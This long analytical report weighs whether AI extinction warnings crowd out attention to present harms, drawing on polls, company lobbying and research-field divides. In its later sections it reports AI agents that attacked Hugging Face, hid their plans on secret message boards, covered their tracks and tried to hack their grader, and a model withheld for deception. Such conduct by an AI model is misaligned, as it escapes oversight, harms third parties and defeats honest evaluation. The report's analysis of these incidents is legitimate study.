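Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That goes further than the ratings, which did not measure worry. Participants rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same, which is odd if one of them could end humanity. A ten-point scale can't show that one harm is thousands of times worse than another, so these ratings are a poor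 guide to how people would rank the two.

### What five headlines cannot show

Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, but the public has heard warnings about extinction for years, and longer exposure might have a different effect. The study of a Harvard audience, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, comes closer to testing this. Attendees heard about an hour of talk, discussion and questions with Nate Soares in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. But Soares co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience about present harms.

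A more basic limitation is that people who rate two harms separately don't have to choose between them. A lawmaker could read about extinction, care as much as ever about discrimination, and still use a committee's only free afternoon for a hearing on superintelligence. Party leaders, staff and lobbyists also influence that choice, and they are unlike Prolific users answering alone at home.

Newsrooms have similar constraints. Editors consider what rivals are publishing and which stories readers will click on, so they may choose a striking prediction of doom over a careful report on benefits software. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarming coverage of AI often has existential themes. To find out whether it displaces other coverage, researchers would have to count the stories on present harms that newspapers ran before and after major warnings, and compare the change with that at newspapers that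 gave the warnings little space.

### Laws, searches, followers and grants

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher looked for signs of crowding out in policy, web searches, social media, funding and the history of environmentalism.

The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came out five months after the Statement on AI Risk, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy since June. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing national and international processes were the best place to address bias and misinformation. This division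 of labour is sensible as long as those processes get enough attention to keep such harms from being crowded out.

The researcher used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. Most of the effects were too small to tell apart from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, by 0.3. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3, and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

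The two clear rises were in searches for a critic and an organisation, and the two clear falls were in searches for subjects. Perhaps the controversy made the critics better known without making more people look up the problems they study. Four results are far too few to establish that, and "copyright" includes many searches that have nothing to do with AI. The estimates also assume that nothing else, such as a new product or a lawsuit, affected interest in both existential risk and the other topics. The researcher admitted that this was not true and called the evidence weak.

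People who work on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. Large foundations kept funding groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute, though grants can take many months to arrange, so a change of priorities might not have been visible yet.

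Some people compare talk of extinction to climate campaigning, which they say nobody accuses of distracting the public from overfishing or the loss of habitats. The researcher was not convinced, because few environmentalists care only about those immediate problems, and the ones who do sometimes complain that climate change gets all the attention. The history of air pollution doesn't clearly support either side. It contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that it deserved some of the effort that went into climate policy, but rich countries mostly dealt with their air pollution before they began to care about climate change.

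The researcher found some reason to think that attention to extinction had not so far reduced attention to present harms, but stressed that no strand of evidence was conclusive. The researcher also disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction and writing for effective altruists, many of whom share that worry. These ties matter most in the choice of measures. For instance, a critic's follower count measures fame, which may have little to do with whether a legislature acts on biased software. The evidence also stops in November 2023, too early to show any slow shift in laws or budgets.

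The researcher eventually came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would no longer argue about distraction. This is partly right, because someone who is certain that the extinction risk is zero will regard any attention to it as wasted. But two people who both put the risk at 5% would still want to know whether a public warning about it affects work against fraud and discrimination.

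### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they could not rate every message as important.

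Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

These explanations are plausible, but the test did not check them. Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which was average without it. People also only had to pick a message, not sign anything. In focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore be better at getting people's attention than at getting them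 to act.

The test compares how persuasive the messages are, but it doesn't measure crowding out, which is when hearing one message weakens the response to another. An extinction warning could be the least persuasive of the six without weakening the response to the others, since a message that people ignore is unlikely to distract them. To test for crowding out, Trippenbach and colleagues would have had to show some people an extinction warning first and then measure whether they responded less to the message about jobs.

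The result does matter to a campaign group that can afford only one advertisement, because an advertisement about extinction would take the place of a more effective one about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and want the public to demand rules that would reduce it. To build that demand, they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. If people who fear extinction follow this advice, they will draw more attention to present harms, but the resulting laws might protect children from chatbots without making an AI takeover any less likely.

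### What the public ranks highest

Recent polls do not show that public worry about extinction has replaced worry about present harms. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high priority to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control and protecting workers but differed about the environment.

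A poll that made people choose between two risks produced a clearer ranking. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. As in the UCL survey of researchers, misuse of AI can mean an engineered virus as well as fraud, so the 52% do not necessarily put present harms first.

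Which harms rank highest also depends on what pollsters ask about. The 2026 fear survey by Chapman University in California asked about AI alongside war, illness and crime. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI replacing people at work ranked lower but still in the top 25. Chapman ran the survey in the spring, before the autumn's warnings. In March YouGov asked about technology in general and found that 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, but only 41% about technology ending the human race.

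Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 41% come from different questions and different kinds of sample, so the gap between them does not show that fear of extinction nearly doubled in six months. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, whereas YouGov asked about a technology that "will" end the human race. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while YouGov relies on volunteers who sign themselves up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of attitudes to AI and leaves out all polls of such volunteers because these can be badly wrong. Hoes and Gilardi also used volunteers, but this matters less in an experiment, where chance decides which volunteers see which headlines.

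People can also express concern about extinction without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. A belief that changes so few people's priorities is unlikely to have drawn much attention away from other issues.

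Trends over time also count against the idea that warnings about extinction strongly crowd out public concern about other harms. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. On a similar question from Quinnipiac University (2026), the share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov found during 2025 that concern about extinction and strong concern about several particular effects of AI had risen together, although fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. AI was improving throughout, which could have raised every kind of concern at once. The trends cannot rule out that concern about jobs would have risen even faster without the warnings about extinction.

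### How to test the claim on lawmakers

Lawmakers' attention is harder to study, partly because they choose which warnings to hear. By Hinton's account, the senators at his October briefing already cared about the risk. If they later neglected bias in hiring, nobody could tell whether the briefing was the reason.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could offer state legislators in the United States briefings of equal length, and randomly assign each office to hear about extinction, present harms from AI, or an unrelated subject. Over one legislative session, they would count each office's bills, amendments and hearing questions on present harms, and ask staff to log their hours. Whoever sorts this material should not know which briefing each office received.

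The offices briefed on water pipes would show how much lawmakers do about present harms without prompting. If talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, the offices briefed on extinction would do less than that. The present-harms briefing is a check on the method, because if even that briefing didn't change what lawmakers did, finding no effect from the extinction briefing would be only weak evidence against crowding out.

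The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of the offices briefed on water pipes took some action on present harms, compared with 15% of those briefed on extinction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 900 offices in each of the three groups, or 2,700 in all. This is possible, since the country has more than 7,000 state legislators, though many would refuse. The comparison should include the offices that declined a briefing, since dropping them would bring back the problem of lawmakers choosing what to hear.

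One legislator's office does not control a committee's calendar, however, and legislators who attend a briefing will talk to colleagues who didn't. To test the effect on hearings, researchers would have to assign whole committees to a briefing and compare the hours each spent on present harms. There are far fewer committees than legislators, so many states would need to take part, probably for several legislative sessions.

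## Whether extinction warnings serve the companies that give them

The warnings that reached most people in 2026 came first from employees of AI companies and then from those companies' executives. Many critics concluded that the companies were using fear of extinction to sell their products, influence the law or distract from other harms.

### September 2026

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. Coxon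 said that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September they had 169 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts that at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Some people will have viewed the posts more than once, so they had fewer readers than views.

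Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The copy of his reply that Marcus published on 10 September shows 37.2 million views. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that the figure was "not unreasonable", Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

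Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a global slowdown, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), calls this a real reversal. Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature, because models then could not act as coherent agents. But AI systems were now helping to build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that summer OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

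In *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) points out that only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan was a commitment. Anthropic would give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two steps were requests to everyone else.

Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI regulation, according to a Guardian story of 16 September that Franzen (2026) links to in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson also dismissed the concerns. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) names Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among those who joined Trump for the announcement.

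### How a warning could pay

In several interviews that autumn, Timnit Gebru accused the companies of acting out of self-interest. She argued in part that fear works as advertising, because a system that could destroy humanity would have to be extremely powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. She told Democracy Now! that technology leaders were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Richard Seymour makes the same accusation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Axios noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, timing that added to the suspicion.

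Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own benefit. In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, she argued that executives who tell the government that AI is frighteningly powerful also tell it to keep AI away from their rivals. She called the White House ceremony a performance and said self-regulation was exactly what the companies wanted. In an older interview, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said OpenAI tended to ask for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use".

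Talk of extinction may also help companies avoid other subjects. In the headline of a September interview that Moskovitz shared, WIRED quotes Gebru as saying that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". Her main example is the attack on Hugging Face. She told The Paper (澎湃新闻) that OpenAI had trained models to exploit software flaws and then tested them without properly isolating them from the internet, so the models did what they had been trained to do. In her view, people discussed a superpowerful AI that had escaped when they should have asked why the testers were so careless.

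Gebru applied the same argument to weapons. The interviewer described American news reports about a military AI system that mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. A patrol was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that the report about it was wrong and had been written by AI. Gebru said the story of a "machine god" leads people to trust such systems with decisions that could start a war. She also pointed out that the executives who warn about extinction work with the US military.

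Marcus's accusation is different because it does not require anyone to be dishonest, and he thinks there is good reason to believe that people at these companies are sincerely afraid. But he argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies wealthier and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever somebody screams that AI will kill us all. He estimates that people who fear extinction have also raised perhaps close to a billion dollars for their own work. He thinks the resulting concentration of power is highly dangerous, and that helping OpenAI and Anthropic to grow could be among humanity's worst mistakes.

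In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) also sets aside what the executives believe. She calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" and notes that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Marcus shows that the warnings and the investment grew together, but not that one caused the other. AI products were also improving, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. The little evidence from September suggests that the warnings deterred investors, since Lennard reports that AI stocks fell during the scare. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public, so the fall shows only what investors thought of other AI companies. By then AI companies could also advertise their systems' power with mathematical discoveries, without making senators want bans.

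Marcus's argument is more convincing as an explanation of how the companies began. Gebru observes that both OpenAI and Anthropic say their founders wanted to save humanity from the dangers of AI. If that is true, fear of extinction helped create two of the companies now racing to build superintelligence, even if it has never increased any company's share price.

### People with less to gain

The warnings are older than the companies. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, and Yudkowsky had been warning of AI catastrophe for years by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. That is weaker evidence of independence, because he had already been making a career in AI for two years.

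Some of the most alarming warnings also come from people who would put the companies out of business. David Krueger, whose academic post and nonprofit are both outside the industry, told Democracy Now!: "We just don't know how to build it safely. End of story." Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told the same program that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", as they do with nuclear bombs. Such a law would ban what OpenAI mainly aims to build, so it is hard to see how the company would profit from it.

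Gebru would reply that outsiders are not always independent. She told Duran that the billionaires who talk about existential risk are the same people who have been investing in AI. Her example in the Chinese interview is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and which Amodei has suggested as an embedded evaluator. She says its backers include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that people at the two organisations belong to the same social circle and sometimes marry each other. These ties are a serious objection to METR as an auditor, but they do little to explain the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, who had spent their careers developing neural networks and had good reason to be proud of them.

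Philip Ball complains instead that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that audiences assume the people who make the technology know best. That may explain why a junior researcher's posts alarmed more people than Bostrom's book did, but it does not show that the industry invented the idea of extinction risk.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner answered Gebru by pointing to people who had given up jobs and money to speak out. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the following weekend, one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving to join METR. Staying would have paid extremely well. Kornbluh (2026) writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic's share sale left hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each. But employees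 who resign can usually keep shares they have already earned, so outsiders cannot tell how much Coxon gave up.

A resignation is good evidence that the person who resigned is sincere, but little evidence about the executives who stayed. Coxon's posts are more useful on that point. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear. A company that used fear as advertising would instead sound more frightened in public than in private. This is one man's testimony, but internal emails could confirm or refute it.

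### Limits that would bind the speaker

People who are only advertising do not normally ask for restrictions on what they sell. In his November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation, all of which would apply to Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader pacing of the most advanced development.

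Even so, a rule that binds everyone can benefit the leading company. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and a law makes both companies develop AI at half speed. The rival now needs a year to reach the point where Anthropic is today, so the law has doubled the lead. A fixed ceiling on how capable models may be would shrink the lead, because rivals could catch up while Anthropic waited. Audits are also easier to afford for a company worth over a trillion dollars than for a new one. Whether a proposal is self-serving therefore depends on what kind of limit it sets and which companies are near that limit.

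Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but in September Amodei also admitted what an advertiser would have left out, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators would help with that only if they could publish their findings without Anthropic's permission and people outside the company trusted them.

### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay by its chief executive. In 2025 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted different policies. In March OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws and to rely on voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In June Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the New York Times against a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and in September Anthropic endorsed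 a California bill on safety disclosures that much of the industry had opposed. Investors in leading AI companies later backed a campaign of more than $10 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had got a state AI safety law passed.

OpenAI's request supports Gebru's claim that companies want to police themselves. But the request was mostly about innovation and competition with China, not extinction. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 100 news articles, in which they identified 249 instances of large AI companies capturing regulators. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires AI to advance.

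These stories make AI sound safer, or at least too valuable to restrain. If fear of extinction were the companies' main tool for capturing regulators, we would expect to find it among these stories. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a sample of news articles misses what lobbyists say in private, and appeals to the national interest can include the fear that China will build superintelligence first. Gebru herself says companies often combine their warnings with Cold War language about China.

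Anthropic's record is harder to interpret because its support for the California bill could reflect sincere concern, or a wish to put rivals under the same burden it had already taken on by publishing safety plans. The accusation of self-interest could become impossible to disprove if companies that oppose rules are accused of escaping regulation and companies that support them are accused of capturing it. A fairer test is whether the rules would cover what the company already does and whether someone outside the company could enforce them.

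The White House standards fail that test because they are voluntary, and Anthropic signed them along with everyone else. Amodei's November principles do better because they would be law and would cover unreleased models, but they are still only proposals. If Anthropic spent as much money and effort getting them passed as companies usually spend stopping a bill, that would be strong evidence against Gebru's view.

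### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

This cost OpenAI money, since it could not sell a model it had already paid to build. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have released the model and boasted about it. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and after the summer's attacks another incident would have been expensive. The news also came the day before the White House ceremony, when it helped OpenAI look responsible. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long. The episode is good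 evidence that a failed safety test can delay a release at OpenAI, but no evidence that the company would permanently give up a profitable product.

The share sales are less informative than either side suggests. Gebru told 澎湃新闻 in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had never been ready to go public and were using safety as an excuse for a delay. Kornbluh describes Anthropic as going public by the end of November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so any delay was short. She also quotes a warning in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks, and doing so helps protect them if shareholders sue, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted such a warning whatever its executives believed.

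Negligence law also weakens the claim that companies talk about extinction to escape liability, because it usually matters in a negligence case whether the company could have foreseen the harm. An executive who has publicly predicted that AI systems will escape control will find it hard to argue in court that such harm was unforeseeable. Gebru makes a stronger argument when she says that the phrase "the model went rogue" shifts blame in public discussion, where no judge examines who built the test.

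### Why the motive does not settle the question

An AI company may benefit if people believe its warnings about extinction, but the warnings could still be true. The company's interest is a reason to seek the opinion of experts who don't stand to gain.

Some invented numbers show how much the motive matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and that the companies would warn about it 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings benefit them. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate to about 14%. The same warning should raise it to 50% if it came from an outsider with nothing to gain, who would also warn 90% of the time if AI were dangerous but only 10% of the time if it were not. If critics proved that the companies would warn 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, because proof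 of a bad motive can cancel the effect of a warning but is not evidence that AI is safe.

Resignations, lobbying records and share prices are evidence about motive, but to find out whether the warnings are true, people have to look at what AI systems do. The best evidence from 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face, which outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's invitation and described in a 91-page report. According to Futrelle's summary of their findings, some 1,200 agents coordinated the attack. They planned both the attack and the attempts to cover it up on secret message boards they had built, where they left tens of thousands of messages. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover".

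Gebru's explanation covers part of this. If OpenAI trained the agents to exploit software flaws and then isolated them badly, their escape is unsurprising. But poor isolation does not explain why they tried to hide what they had done or why, as Amodei says, they tried to hack the system that graded them. Cotra's comparison is a feeling rather than a measurement, and the agents were persistent and well organised but not superhuman.

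One can blame OpenAI and still take the danger seriously. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call the summer's tests improperly designed and the harm foreseeable, much as Gebru does, but they also regard alignment as an unsolved technical problem, much as Amodei does. They conclude that the law should cover experiments inside AI companies as well as products on sale. They cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which tests had gone wrong.

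Gebru says she does not believe claims by people who leave these companies unless they publish their data and code for other researchers to check. She also wants cybersecurity experts from outside METR's circle to examine the companies' practices. For the Hugging Face attack, such a review would be more useful than further argument about who profits. Whatever the executives' motives, Amodei's case for a slowdown would be weaker if the experts read the agents' messages and found only careless testing. If they found that the agents had deliberately concealed what they were doing, Gebru would need a better explanation than marketing.

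## How the two priorities divide research and funding

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the laboratory runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Researchers who study biased hiring software usually publish at different conferences, with different co-authors, and apply to different foundations.

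### What the two fields write about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, all of which had appeared by July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete output of that field's two main conferences since both began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so its papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, supplemented by papers from 35 laboratories and individual authors, many of them not yet peer reviewed.

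They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes:

| Mode | Discusses the other field's positions | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
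|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes, but side by side, avoiding the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes, with the disagreements set out openly | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No, because it rejects the other field's approach | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text the researchers could not get. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some of the confrontational papers argue that people who fear losing control of AI overestimate how well it works. Safety researchers wrote most of the papers in the coexistence and bridging groups.

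"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the group would also include a paper on bias in medical software that had no reason to mention an AI takeover. Specialists in most neighbouring fields probably ignore each other too, and the study doesn't compare these two fields with another pair. The 95.4% figure does show that the public quarrel between the two communities takes up very little of their research.

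Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers cover racial disparities, facial recognition, worker surveillance, and how people can contest automated decisions. Safety papers cover catastrophic risks, hidden backdoors, AI systems that improve themselves, and collusion between AI agents. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, misuse, weak governance, and how to teach AI what people value.

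The ethics literature also focuses on different harms than the best-known critics do. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled papers by the risks they covered, they used the label for bias in automated decisions 843 times. They used the labels for abuse of data workers and copyright 16 times each, and the label for lost jobs and wages 15 times. Gebru and colleagues put exploited workers and "data theft" at the top of their 2023 list of harms. The gap is very large, although the counts may miss some minor themes because a paper could have only three labels.

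When the two fields work separately, researchers in one may not notice that their remedy causes a problem studied in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalised groups. A team that tested only for toxicity would have judged those methods successful.

The exact counts are less reliable than they look because the ethics count omits fairness research published in journals or at general AI conferences, and the safety count depends on which laboratories the researchers chose. The researchers also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and where papers bridging ethics and safety would probably be common.

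The scoring has problems too. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand: the 172 that the model had at first not classed as disengaged, and 100 of the more than 3,300 that it had. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where these persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The sample of 100 is also small. If the model had wrongly classed 1% of the disengaged group, the study would have missed about 34 papers, a fifth of the number it found in the other three modes. Even so, the disengaged share would fall to 90% only if the model had misplaced about 190 papers.

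### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample.

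One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The share was 73.5% among collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% among those that involved an ethics researcher. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would be between members of the same group.

Part of the 83.1% comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to a field by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together are more likely to get the same label. They also describe the people in these collaborations as exclusively focused on one field, which cannot be true of all of them. If someone who had written only about safety shared a paper with someone who had written only about ethics, that paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. So the 17% of collaborations that cross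 the divide must involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. That share is surprisingly large for two fields described as separate, though a single word such as "transparency" or "validation" could be enough to put an author in this group.

The study's summary also states that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these connections. When they randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people account for most of the connections in this network regardless of their field, so the result is weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

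Distances in the network are similarly mixed. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But such a chain connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

### One problem, two kinds of answer

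Researchers in both fields worry about models whose workings nobody can read directly, but they want different things from an explanation. Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application from someone who earns $40,000 a year and owes $9,000 on credit cards.

An ethics researcher might ask what the applicant can do about the decision. One method is to vary the details of the application, without examining the network's internals, and look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. For example, paying off $2,000 of the debt might be enough. The explanation succeeds if the applicant understands it and can either act on it or use it to challenge the bank. An explanation that the applicant would have been approved if they were ten years younger might be accurate and could help a lawyer challenge the decision, but it would be useless as advice.

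A safety researcher would be more likely to ask what the network is computing and how it will behave in cases nobody has tried. One approach is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal steps. The researcher might train a second network to separate the first one's internal signals into recognisable features, such as high debt, then alter one feature and check whether the decision changes as predicted. The work succeeds if the researcher can predict and steer the network's behaviour. With a far more capable system, success could mean finding a hidden goal before the system acts on it. However, the results can easily mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a warning that tools meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

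Either researcher could succeed without solving the other's problem. The advice about the debt could be correct even if the network was using applicants' neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race, and a laboratory could map the entire network without the applicant learning why they were refused. But the methods can also help each other. A search through the network's internal features might show that it relied on neighbourhoods, and the ethics researcher would know why that mattered.

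The two fields already exchange some methods. Researchers in both use autoencoders, a type of network that compresses information, to look for bias in one field and for recognisable concepts in the other. But only 3% to 10% of papers that engage with or combine both fields, depending on how they do so, work on transparency methods like these, compared with 19% of papers that do neither. Most of the technical work on opaque models therefore happens within one field or the other.

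### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is one of the main funders of work on extinction risk from AI. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million that year. Its spending on AI has grown quickly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, reports that it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

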